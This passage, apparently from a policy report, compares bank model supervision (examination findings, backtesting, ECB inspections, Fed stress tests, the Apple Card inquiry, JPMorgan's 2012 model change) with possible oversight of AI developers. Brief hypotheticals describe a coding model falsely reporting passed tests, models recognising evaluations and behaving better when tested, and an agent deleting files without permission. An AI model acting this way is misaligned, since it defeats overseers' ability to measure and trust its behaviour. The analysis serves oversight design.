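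Examining a bank's internal checks saves a great deal of work, because the bank's staff know its models better than examiners do and have all year to study them. But examiners can miss an error that the bank's builders and validators share, because the records will show no disagreement. The method suits an AI developer only if the developer has people whose job is to criticise its models and who can delay a release when they are not satisfied. If it has no such people, its supervisor can record that fact but will have no internal checks to examine.

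Examiners now rely even more on the bank to confirm that it has corrected a fault. Guynn and Williams (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve's supervision division, told its examiners in April not to repeat an internal auditor's check of a correction unless the bank's audit was missing or inadequate. Their *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* also told examiners not to wait to see whether a correction lasted. Examiners could issue a new finding if it failed.

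Under the same memorandum, supervisors now needed a senior official's approval for "horizontal" reviews, in which they examine one subject at several large banks and compare the results. (The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) replaced the April version on 24 September.) An AI supervisor would need such comparisons more than a bank supervisor does. Because there are only a handful of developers and no agreed measure of safety, comparing how they handle the same problem may be the best way to tell whether one developer's testing is unusually thin.

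### When examiners can issue a finding

Until this year, no regulation defined the conditions for a matter requiring attention. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to narrow them, and on 27 August 2026 they adopted a final rule, which took effect on 2 November. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out the new test. Examiners can issue a finding if the bank has broken a banking law. Otherwise they have to show that it departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and that the departure meets one of these conditions:

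- It has already materially harmed the bank's finances.
- It could reasonably be expected to do so, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- It could reasonably be expected to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which protects depositors when a bank fails.

The rule also defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual ground for a formal order. Under this definition, future harm must be likely, which is a higher bar than a reasonable expectation. The definition makes a vague phrase clearer, but the agencies declined to put a number on "likely" or "material", and they will treat smaller harms as material at riskier and more complex banks. Much still depends on the examiner's judgment, which must now rest on "objective facts and sound reasoning" that the examiner shares with the bank.

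For anything less serious, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". The bank can decide what to do about it and does not have to show it to the board.

If a large card lender has never validated its main model, an examiner may easily show that material harm is to be expected. At a bank with a modest card business, the examiner will probably record the missing validation report only as an observation.

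The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. A supporter complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Opponents replied that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered in the Federal Register (2026) that opponents had not demonstrated this link and that the agencies' own experience as supervisors did not support it.

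For models, the opponents seem to have the stronger case. A bank that skips validation also deprives the examiner of the evidence needed to show that harm should be expected, so poorer records make a finding about them harder to justify. The agencies did leave examiners some leeway, since "reasonably foreseeable" conditions can include a range of possible outcomes, not just the most probable one.

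The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, as the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor noted. In the April memorandum, Guynn and Williams limited safety-and-soundness findings to faults that had done significant financial harm to the bank or created "a significant probability of significant harm". If a bank found such a fault itself and promptly began correcting it, examiners would normally make only an observation.

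Supervisors are also applying the narrower standards to old findings. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that the Federal Reserve has closed or downgraded a number of them. The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding findings and will reissue or close them. The OCC may also limit which legal violations can support a finding. It proposed standards for this on the day of the final rule, according to a law firm advisory, Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026).

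Apart from breaches of law, all these tests concern harm to the bank or to the insurance fund. The OCC and the FDIC excluded damage to a bank's reputation unless it affects the bank's finances, and they treated risks to the wider financial system as a separate subject. A legislature that borrowed these tests for AI would have to specify which harms to others also count. It would also have to say how much evidence a supervisor needs for a harm that has never happened, because requiring proof that damage is probable could rule out most early findings.

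### A credit-card model after unexpected losses

A hypothetical case shows what a good file allows an examiner to do. A bank uses a model to decide who gets a credit card. The model predicts that 3% of new customers will default within a year, so the bank opens 100,000 accounts and expects 3,000 defaults, but 4,600 customers default. At an average loss of $5,000 each, the extra 1,600 defaults cost the bank $8 million.

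The examiner starts with the inventory entry, which states that the bank built the model for branch applicants. The exceptions log shows that in March the marketing department got temporary permission to use it for online applicants as well, with validation to follow, but nobody ever did the validation. Branch staff check each applicant's payslips, according to the builders' section on data, while online applicants simply type in their income.

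Monitoring reports give the results for each group:

| How the customer applied | Accounts | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a branch | 80,000 | 2,400 | 2,480 | 3.1% |
| Online | 20,000 | 600 | 2,120 | 10.6% |

Online customers account for 1,520 of the 1,600 extra defaults, which is too many to be chance. A recession is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have hurt branch customers too, and they defaulted almost exactly as often as the model predicted. The model was built for branch customers, and it underestimated defaults when the bank applied it to online customers.

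The examiner can also ask the bank to obtain payslips for a sample of the online customers and rerun the model with their true incomes. If the average prediction for that group rises from 3% to 8%, exaggerated incomes explain most of the failure. The rest has another cause, perhaps that online applicants often apply for several cards at once.

The file also contains dates and names. Suppose a report in June showed that online customers were missing their first payments at three times the usual rate, and the bank kept accepting new ones until November. The examiner can see who received the report, who granted the exception in March and who should have ended it. These are management failures, and the bank can correct them without changing the model's formulas.

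The examiner can't reconstruct everything from the file, which is the bank's own account. To learn whether the head of marketing understood the risk, the examiner needs emails and interviews. If nobody had logged the exception, the examiner would have had to notice that the applications did not match the purpose stated in the inventory. An $8 million loss also may not count as material at a very large bank, in which case this well-documented failure might still produce only an observation.

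### What an AI developer has instead

AI developers produce several documents that resemble parts of a bank's file. A system card is a report, published with a new model, that describes the model's tests and known problems. A safety framework is the developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then apply. In a risk report, the developer argues that the remaining danger is acceptable. Evaluation logs contain the questions, answers and scores from tests. Training records include the data, code and settings that produced the model, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers publish the first three and mostly keep the logs and training records to themselves.

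| In a bank's file | Nearest counterpart at an AI developer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | **None published** | A system card covers a model chosen for release, not every model in internal use or development |
| Statement of purpose | System card, usage policy | A general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare with its use |
| Data and assumptions | Training records | The data is too large for anyone to check item by item |
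| Development tests | Evaluation logs | Little; the logs may be fuller than a bank's |
| Validation report | System card, risk report | The developer's own staff usually write both |
| Monitoring results | Logs of use, incident reports | No agreed measure of failure comparable to a default rate |
| Log of changes | Training records, code history | A person's reasons for a change that an AI system made |
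| Log of exceptions | **None published**; the safety framework sets the rules | A standing record of departures from those rules |
| Cases in which a reviewer got a model changed | **None published** | Evidence of effective challenge |

The gaps are mostly in the records of decisions. An examiner at an AI company could probably learn more about how a model performed in tests than a bank examiner usually can, but would have more trouble learning who had objected to a release or what happened when the company departed from its own policy. Developers may well keep such records privately. A supervisor should first request a full inventory of the company's models, including those it uses only internally. An inventory is also one of the least burdensome things a law could require.

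The log of changes presents a newer difficulty when AI writes much of the code. A bank examiner can ask the builder of a model why he or she made a particular choice. An AI developer's code history will show exactly what changed, but the person who approved the change may not be able to explain it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised and approved the result.

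To test for this directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer without help from AI. If the people questioned did not understand the work well enough, development that depended on it would stop until they did. No published scheme for checking frontier developers requires such a test. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but does not require access to the code, the development process or the people involved. Bank examiners, by contrast, conduct interviews as an ordinary part of their job.

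### Tracing a failure to a training choice

The examiner of the card model could trace its failure to unverified incomes because the model's formula shows how income affects its output. Nobody can read a frontier model that way. Even the proposed comprehension audits would not require researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, tries to apply the SR 11-7 framework to generative AI. It says that testing the integrity of the data behind a large model is virtually impossible, and that the model's complexity makes its outputs hard to explain. These models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers and a reviewer may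 be unable to reproduce a failure exactly. Some of these obstacles would be smaller at the developer. A bank that buys a model learns little about how the seller made it, whereas a supervisor with compelled access could see the training records.

Bank supervisors have never insisted on a complete explanation either. SR 26-2 says that for some models, comparing results with another model's may be more practical than evaluating the theory. In 2021 the OCC asked only that a model be as explainable as its use and risks required. In the card example, the strongest evidence came from comparing two groups of customers who differed in how they applied, not from the formula.

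An AI examiner could make a similar comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a coding model starts to report that its programs passed tests that it never ran. The examiner has the developer run the same evaluation on every saved copy of the model, and finds that the behaviour is rare up to and including the fortieth checkpoint and common from the forty-first. The training records show that between those two checkpoints the developer began to reward the model for finishing tasks quickly. The developer can then repeat that stage of training from the fortieth checkpoint without the new reward. If the false reports stay rare, the reward very probably caused them, though nobody can yet say what changed inside the model or why it gave any particular false answer.

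This would support a finding and tell the developer what to correct, which is most of what a bank examiner gets from a file. It will not always work. A developer may change the data, the reward and the code in the same week, and repeating a long stage of training on a frontier model is expensive. A cheaper experiment on a small model may miss a fault that appears only in a large one. Some faults also emerge gradually, without any single change causing them.

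The method depends on records that a developer might otherwise have no reason to keep for long, especially checkpoints and a dated list of changes to training. If a law gave supervisors access but did not require developers to keep these records, supervisors could show that a model had failed but often could not show why. But checkpoints are complete sets of weights, so the supervisor may have to watch while the developer runs the comparison on its own machines.

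## How supervisors test a model without taking the bank's word

To catch errors that a bank's own checks miss, supervisors also use methods that depend less on the bank's opinion of its model. They compare forecasts with later results, send inspectors to examine in detail how a model works, run their own model on the bank's data, or re-analyse the bank's past decisions. The bank still supplies most of the raw data, so supervisors who doubt its conclusions must either trust its records or check them separately.

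### Counting the days a trading model got wrong

Suppose a bank's model puts its one-day Value at Risk (the loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100) at $10 million on Monday evening. If the bank loses more than that on Tuesday, say $13 million, supervisors count an exception.

The Basel Committee is an international body of bank supervisors, and national authorities write its standards into their own rules. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains a form of backtesting often called the traffic-light test. The bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, which is roughly a year. An accurate model should produce two or three. The count places the model in a green, amber or red zone and sets a multiplier:

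| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales up the model's estimate of risk to set the bank's required capital. Leaving aside other parts of the formula, a bank with an estimate of $200 million needs $300 million in capital if it is in the green zone, $340 million if it has five exceptions, and $400 million if it has ten. A poor record raises the requirement even if nobody can explain what is wrong with the model.

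The Committee based the multipliers on how much a model appears to understate losses. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, so the model seems to cover 98% of days when it should cover 99%. If daily results followed a bell curve, the true 99% loss would be about 13% larger than the 98% loss, and raising 1.50 by 13% gives roughly 1.70. The Committee also took into account that extreme losses are often more common than a bell curve implies.

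The difficulty is that luck affects the count. If each day carries an independent 1% chance of an exception, the chance of none in 250 days is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. Adding the chances of one, two, three and four exceptions brings the total to 89.2%. An accurate model therefore lands outside the green zone about 11% of the time. A model that really covers only 97% of days, and so fails three times as often as it should, stays green about 13% of the time. The Basel Committee's figures give the chances for other models as well:

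| Days the model really covers | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result. Lowering the threshold would catch more bad models but also reject more good ones. No single threshold avoids both errors, so the Committee chose three zones. It wants supervisors to ask for more information about an amber model before they act, whereas a red result is almost never due to chance.

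Banks also have to decide what counts as a day's result. The model estimates what could happen to the positions the bank holds at the end of the day, but the next day traders buy and sell, and the bank collects fees. Fees can hide a loss that the model should have predicted, and new trades can cause a loss that the model wasn't meant to predict. The Committee makes banks run the test twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had if nobody had traded, and uses the higher count to decide the zone.

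The test also ignores the size of a loss. Against a $10 million estimate, losses of $11 million and $500 million each count as one exception. Bad days tend to cluster in a crisis, so the assumption that exceptions are independent fails when it matters most. A bank may also replace its model during the year, as JPMorgan did in 2012, leaving a record that mostly reflects the old one. Even so, an official can apply the test without understanding the model, and ten exceptions count against the bank whatever explanation it offers.

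### Sending inspectors to take the models apart

A count of exceptions does not show why a model fails, so inspectors have to study the model itself. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, did this on a large scale from 2016. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports on 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks.

The review covered the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. A bank needs capital equal to a set share of its total risk-weighted assets. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50%, for example, adds €50 million to that total. A bank that uses its own model can reduce the risk weight, and so the capital it needs, by estimating a lower risk. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors and others worried that these models were producing different results for reasons unrelated to risk.

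The ECB concentrated on the most important credit models and on almost all trading models. Inspectors from the ECB and national authorities followed a common method. In every investigation of a credit model, they also checked the quality of the bank's input data instead of accepting it as given. They graded each fault from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). The ECB then sent banks legally binding decisions with deadlines, many of them 12 to 18 months away.

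Inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two most serious grades. The ECB issued or was preparing 253 decisions. About 74% of these contained at least one "limitation", which restricts how a bank may use a model or changes its results. For example, the ECB might bar a model from certain loans or make the bank raise its estimates. Repairing a fault could take more than a year, so the ECB imposed limitations at once where the fault had made a bank's capital requirement too low.

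These limitations, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets under the models by an estimated 12%, or about €275 billion. If banks had to hold capital equal to 10% of that increase, they would have needed another €27.5 billion. Supervisors could not have produced such a figure by comparing files with one another, and it is the best evidence that intensive inspection can change what banks do.

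The number of findings is weaker evidence. The ECB acknowledges that some arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently or because the rules had been unclear, so a bank could receive a finding for doing what its previous supervisor had accepted. The ECB also concluded that banks could go on using their models. And the rise in risk-weighted assets shows that the ECB demanded more caution, which is not the same as showing that the earlier estimates had turned out wrong. (Economists have used other data to study whether banks understate their risks deliberately.)

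The review casts doubt on whether supervisors can rely on a bank's internal checks. In every investigation of models for counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade will fail to pay), inspectors found at least one fault in validation or governance, and in 60% of them they found a serious one. An examiner who had read only the reports of the banks' own validators might have missed these faults. The ECB told banks to strengthen their independent validators.

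Trading models did not do much better, with about 60% of investigations producing a serious finding on the method for calculating Value at Risk. *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*, a Risk.net news article, reports 900 issues in total and a resulting €11 billion increase in risk-weighted assets for trading. These banks already had to backtest their models, so backtesting had not been enough to remove the faults.

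Inspectors had the most trouble with loans that rarely default, such as those to large companies and other banks. If a bank lends to 200 large companies and the true default rate is 0.2% a year, it should expect two defaults in five years and has about a 13% chance of seeing none. The bank can hardly estimate a default rate from so few defaults, let alone how much it loses when a borrower defaults. Many banks had used data from elsewhere, and some had estimated losses without any representative data. In 96% of the investigations into models for these loans, inspectors found at least one serious fault in the estimates of defaults or losses.

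Bank supervisors set an important precedent for AI when they stopped relying on banks' models for loans whose failures were too rare to measure. The ECB imposed backstops that limited how far a bank could rely on its own estimates, rather than finding a better test. The latest Basel standards no longer let banks model their losses on some of these loans at all.

### Running the supervisor's own models

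The Federal Reserve uses its own models in its stress tests, not the banks' models. Congress ordered the tests after the 2008 crisis to find out whether large banks had enough capital to survive a severe recession. Most banks with more than $250 billion in assets take part every year, and those with $100 billion to $250 billion generally do so every other year.

The Federal Reserve starts with a hypothetical recession scenario that specifies the path of unemployment, house prices and other variables. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock in the test, and some must assume that their largest counterparty defaults. The other main input is data on each bank's loans, securities and income, which banks must submit on standard forms at considerable expense.

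The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models that turn these inputs into a result. Some project losses on loans, some project losses on trading and securities, and some project revenue and costs. The rest combine these projections into the bank's capital ratio (its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) for each of the next nine quarters. The Federal Reserve assumes that the bank's balance sheet stays the same throughout, because otherwise a bank could pass by promising to stop lending in a recession, when households and businesses most need credit.

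The result determines the stress capital buffer, which the bank holds on top of its minimum capital. If a bank's projected capital ratio falls from 12% to 9.5% in the worst quarter, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over four quarters, its buffer is 2.5% plus 0.5%, or 3%. In this year's test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion at 32 banks and found that their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. All of them stayed above the minimum.

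In this test, two banks with identical loans should get identical projected losses, however optimistic their own models are. A bank therefore gains nothing by building a flattering model, and officials can compare banks directly. Reading each bank's validation reports provides neither benefit.

The supervisor's model can also be wrong, and severe recessions are too rare to check it often. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that its models depend on historical relationships and leave out some features specific to each bank. The data also comes from the banks, so a bank that misreports its loans would distort the result whichever model is used.

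#### The dispute over publishing the models

For years the Federal Reserve published only a general description of its models, including lists of the most important variables. Banks objected that they could not see the formula that set their capital requirements, and in December 2024 banking groups sued. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models produced volatile requirements, and the suit prompted the Federal Reserve's proposals of October 2025. The Federal Reserve published the models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to invite comments every year on its scenarios and any important change to the models.

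The Federal Reserve argued that if it published its stress test models, outsiders would find mistakes in them, banks could plan better because they would know how a new line of business would affect their buffers, and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* mentions critics who feared gamesmanship.

Banks could game the published equations by shifting toward loans whose losses the equations understate. Suppose the equations imply that a recession would cost banks 4% of one kind of loan and 6% of another, when the true figure is 6% for both. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second kind to the first reduces its projected losses by $200 million without reducing its real risk. If every large bank does the same, they will all be exposed to the same error, and the system will look safer in the supervisor's model.

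Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, raised a different objection when he dissented from a February 2026 decision to freeze banks' buffers until 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) wanted to consider comments on the models first, so the 2026 test ran without resetting any bank's buffer. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) argued that public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze was already an example because it left banks with outdated buffers. He also complained that the Federal Reserve had made several changes that weakened the 2026 test without making others that would have kept it realistic.

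On 30 September the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will seek comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Large trading banks will now face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

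The Federal Reserve proposed testing banks on the assets they held on 30 September instead of 31 December, to leave time for public comment. The earlier date should also limit one kind of gaming, because if the Fed publishes draft scenarios in October, as it did for the 2026 test, banks will see them too late to rearrange their assets. It does little to stop banks from gaming the models, which will change more slowly, so a bank that finds a generous coefficient could exploit it for years.

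The banks' complaint is fair as long as the test sets a binding requirement, because a firm should be able to challenge a formula that costs it billions. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using stress tests to set capital and instead use them as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Officials could more easily justify keeping such a test secret, but they would then have to persuade a bank to act on a result it could not fully inspect.

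### Re-analysing a lender's decisions after a complaint

Supervisors sometimes need to find out whether a model has already harmed people. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap in his household. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithm considered creditworthiness and not sex, according to PYMNTS's *Apple, Goldman Cleared Of Unlawful Lending Discrimination Claims*, but customers had no way to check this.

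New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) enforced the state's fair-lending laws and supervised the Goldman subsidiary that made the lending decisions. With that authority, it obtained the underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple. It also interviewed applicants and other witnesses. The department published its conclusions in March 2021, about 16 months after the complaints (NYDFS 2021).

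Investigators read the bank's policies for signs that it had judged applicants by sex, then searched the data for unequal results, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. They needed to check the data because a model that never uses an applicant's sex can still treat women worse through another variable that differs between men and women.

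Comparing averages would not have settled the matter. A lender might give $10,000 to anyone with a strong credit record and $6,000 to anyone with a weaker one. If 60% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants have strong records, men will receive $8,400 on average and women $7,600. The $800 gap disappears when an analyst compares men and women with the same records. If a gap remained, the lender would have to explain it.

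NYDFS compared applicants with equivalent credit characteristics in this way and found that men and women had fared about equally. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or in effect. According to Banking Dive, Linda Lacewell, who then headed the department, explained the complaints by saying that people who use a spouse's account as an authorised user may wrongly believe they share the spouse's credit profile. Spouses' credit records can differ greatly even when they share a household budget.

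The weak point of this comparison is the choice of what to hold equal. If some women have thin credit records because their household's accounts have always been in a husband's name, comparing people with equal records leaves that disadvantage out. The finding that Goldman followed the law is therefore compatible with women getting less credit for reasons that predate the card. Lacewell herself called for a broader discussion of equal access to credit. This kind of inquiry also depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining.

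Still, supervisors used compelled data to answer a question that public argument could not settle. Two prominent customers offered evidence from their own households and the bank offered a denial, but neither should have convinced anyone. The access worked in the bank's favour. AI developers who see compelled access only as a threat may be overlooking its value to a company that is telling the truth.

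### Why a clean record proves little about rare AI failures

Each of these methods requires known outcomes. A trading desk makes a profit or loss every day, and a card issuer finds out within a year or two which customers have defaulted. But the AI failures that worry governments most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's security, may never have happened, and a supervisor can't backtest a forecast that such a failure won't happen until one does.

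The obvious substitute is to run the model many times and look for failures, but the number of runs limits what this can show. If the model fails on a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, that chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

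| Clean runs | Failure rate the tester can rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 |

Supervisors can roughly judge a trading model from 250 observations, but they would learn almost nothing about the risk of a rare catastrophe from that many. Even 30,000 runs without a failure may not be reassuring, because they only support an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At that rate, if customers make ten million requests a day of the kind tested, 1,000 would fail each day. If one test run fails, the tester would need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same bound.

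The cost of 30,000 runs depends on the task. At ten cents each, they cost $3,000. If each run is a day-long software project that uses $200 of computing, they cost $6 million, and somebody has to check the results.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer that repeats 300 scenarios 100 times each has 30,000 runs but has tested only 300 situations, and it will miss any failure that occurs only in other situations. Testers often look for the most dangerous situations, much as the stress test assumes a severe recession. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the share of failures among hand-picked cases is not the rate that users will encounter.

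### When a model can recognise a test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This holds for a trading model, because the test consists of ordinary trading days and nothing in the model's inputs reveals that a supervisor is counting exceptions. An AI model, however, may be able to detect a test from its instructions and surroundings. For example, the user's request may be oddly convenient, or the company's files may contain invented names and too few documents. If the model then behaves better than usual, the test will understate how often it fails in ordinary use.

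Much simpler products have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and to run their full pollution controls only during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that deception into the software, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

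This can greatly weaken the 3/*n* bound. Suppose a model detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs then provide evidence about its usual behaviour, so the tester can rule out only a rate of misbehaviour above 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the model detects every test, the runs give no bound on its usual behaviour. A supervisor would not know which case applied, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

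Testers can make a test harder to recognize by replaying requests from real customers. This works fairly well for conversations but less well for an agent that sends emails, moves money or changes software, because the tester has to build a simulated environment for it to act in, and a convincing copy of a company's computer network is expensive.

### Which methods carry over to AI developers

The Apple Card method transfers best to frontier AI. A supervisor could demand the logs of a model's real use and analyse them without relying on the developer's tests. Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent deletes files without permission in fewer than 1 session in 100,000. The supervisor takes the logs of ten million sessions, searches for deletions, and has people check the results. If the claim is true, there should be fewer than 100 cases. If there are 900, the developer was wrong,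 whatever it thinks of its own testing.

Logs can cover ten million sessions, far more than a tester could stage. They also record behaviour in real use, so it matters less whether the model can recognise a test. A supervisor could count failures every month against thresholds set in advance, as in the traffic-light test. Backtesting would therefore still work for failures that are common enough to count and clear enough to recognise. But someone would have to define each failure, and it will be harder to settle whether an agent deleted a file "without permission" than whether a bank lost more than $10 million.

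Logs also have limits. They contain people's private conversations and companies' secrets, and a developer may promise some customers not to keep logs. They don't cover copies of a model that run on other people's computers. A log may show that a model answered a chemistry question but not what the user did next.

The stress test carries over to frontier AI in a reduced form. Officials could write their own tests and run them on every developer's most capable model, which would give them comparable results from tests that no developer had designed. The Federal Reserve's dilemma over publication would be more acute for them, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. Secret questions would suit Appel's kind of stress test, which starts an inquiry, better than one that automatically blocks a release. If a model passed, the 3/*n* limit would still apply,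 and there would still be doubts about whether the model had recognised the test.

AI inspectors could also copy much of the ECB's review by visiting developers, checking the data behind a safety claim, and asking whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But the ECB's inspectors could grade a bank against detailed rules on how to calculate a default rate. AI inspectors would have much less to grade against, so two teams might reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

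None of the four methods can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Banks cope with uncertain losses partly by holding capital, so a supervisor who distrusts a model can require more capital, as happens in the red zone. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that AI agents have no equivalent of this capital. They adapt the usual formula for credit losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the size of the loan. For an agent, they multiply the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads.

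They then prove that if the harm is irreversible, detecting it cannot replace preventing it. The proof assumes that no reviewer can intercept the action before it takes effect. This assumption holds for an agent that acts in milliseconds with nobody watching, but not for one that needs a person's approval for each payment. The result is therefore best read as a reason to require such approvals, or to deny the agent the ability to take the action at all.

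The ECB took a similar position on loans that rarely default. It limited the use of bank estimates that the data could not support, without waiting for enough defaults to prove them wrong. An AI supervisor could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that could not show that its agent was safe to run unattended on a power company's control systems, for example, would have to keep it off them, even if it had passed every test so far.

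## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023: what examiners had and what they missed

Two large American banks each changed a risk model while breaking one of their own risk limits. Reported risk fell in both cases, although neither bank had become safer. JPMorgan made its change in January 2012 and lost about $6.2 billion on the trades concerned. Silicon Valley Bank made its change in April 2022 and collapsed 11 months later. Supervisors had full legal power to inspect both models and had notice of both changes.

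### JPMorgan's new Value at Risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A group of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Two reports reconstruct what happened. A task force of the bank's managers published one in January 2013. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March, and it contains most of the evidence about the OCC, the bank's supervisor.

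In mid-January 2012 the Value at Risk of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), an estimate of its loss on a bad trading day, passed its limit of $95 million. This pushed JPMorgan over its bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Managers temporarily raised that limit and pressed for quick approval of a new model that the CIO had been developing. The new model came into use at the end of the month and put the CIO's Value at Risk at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old one.

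Part of the drop came from an arithmetic error. Staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between Excel spreadsheets. One formula divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made the result half what it should have been. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the volatility in the model. The bank had expected a lower figure from the new method anyway, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

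The model had gone through the kind of validation process that SR 11-7 had described nine months earlier, so an examiner who checked only whether it had been validated would have found no problem. But the bank's reviewers had approved it on condition that the CIO automate the spreadsheets, which the CIO never did. The developer had never built a Value at Risk model before, and the task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the review.

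The lower figure left the traders room to add to their positions without breaching the limit. The face value of their portfolio rose from about $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Other measures still gave warnings, and by the end of April the CIO had breached its risk limits more than 330 times. In late February, a different calculation suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed this as "garbage". The estimate was within 2% of the final loss, though that may have been partly luck.

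The head of the CIO stopped the trading on 23 March, and newspapers reported on the huge positions two weeks later. On 10 May JPMorgan announced that it had lost about $2 billion and had gone back to the old model. Under that model, the CIO's average Value at Risk in the first quarter was $129 million, not the $67 million the bank had reported in April.

The OCC had some of this information early. The bank's routine reports covered the limit breaches and the new model. The Senate subcommittee criticised examiners for failing to investigate the breaches or question a model that cut reported risk so sharply. Examiners also failed to notice when the CIO's monthly management reports stopped arriving. But the bank withheld the fact that the portfolio had tripled, and it left the portfolio's results out of standard reports. After the newspaper stories, it described the trades as a hedge against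 other losses, and examiners at first accepted this.

The OCC had also missed an earlier opportunity. In December 2010 its examiners told the CIO to document its investment decisions properly. The head of the CIO objected strongly, and the agency did not make sure the bank complied.

### Silicon Valley Bank's longer-lasting deposits

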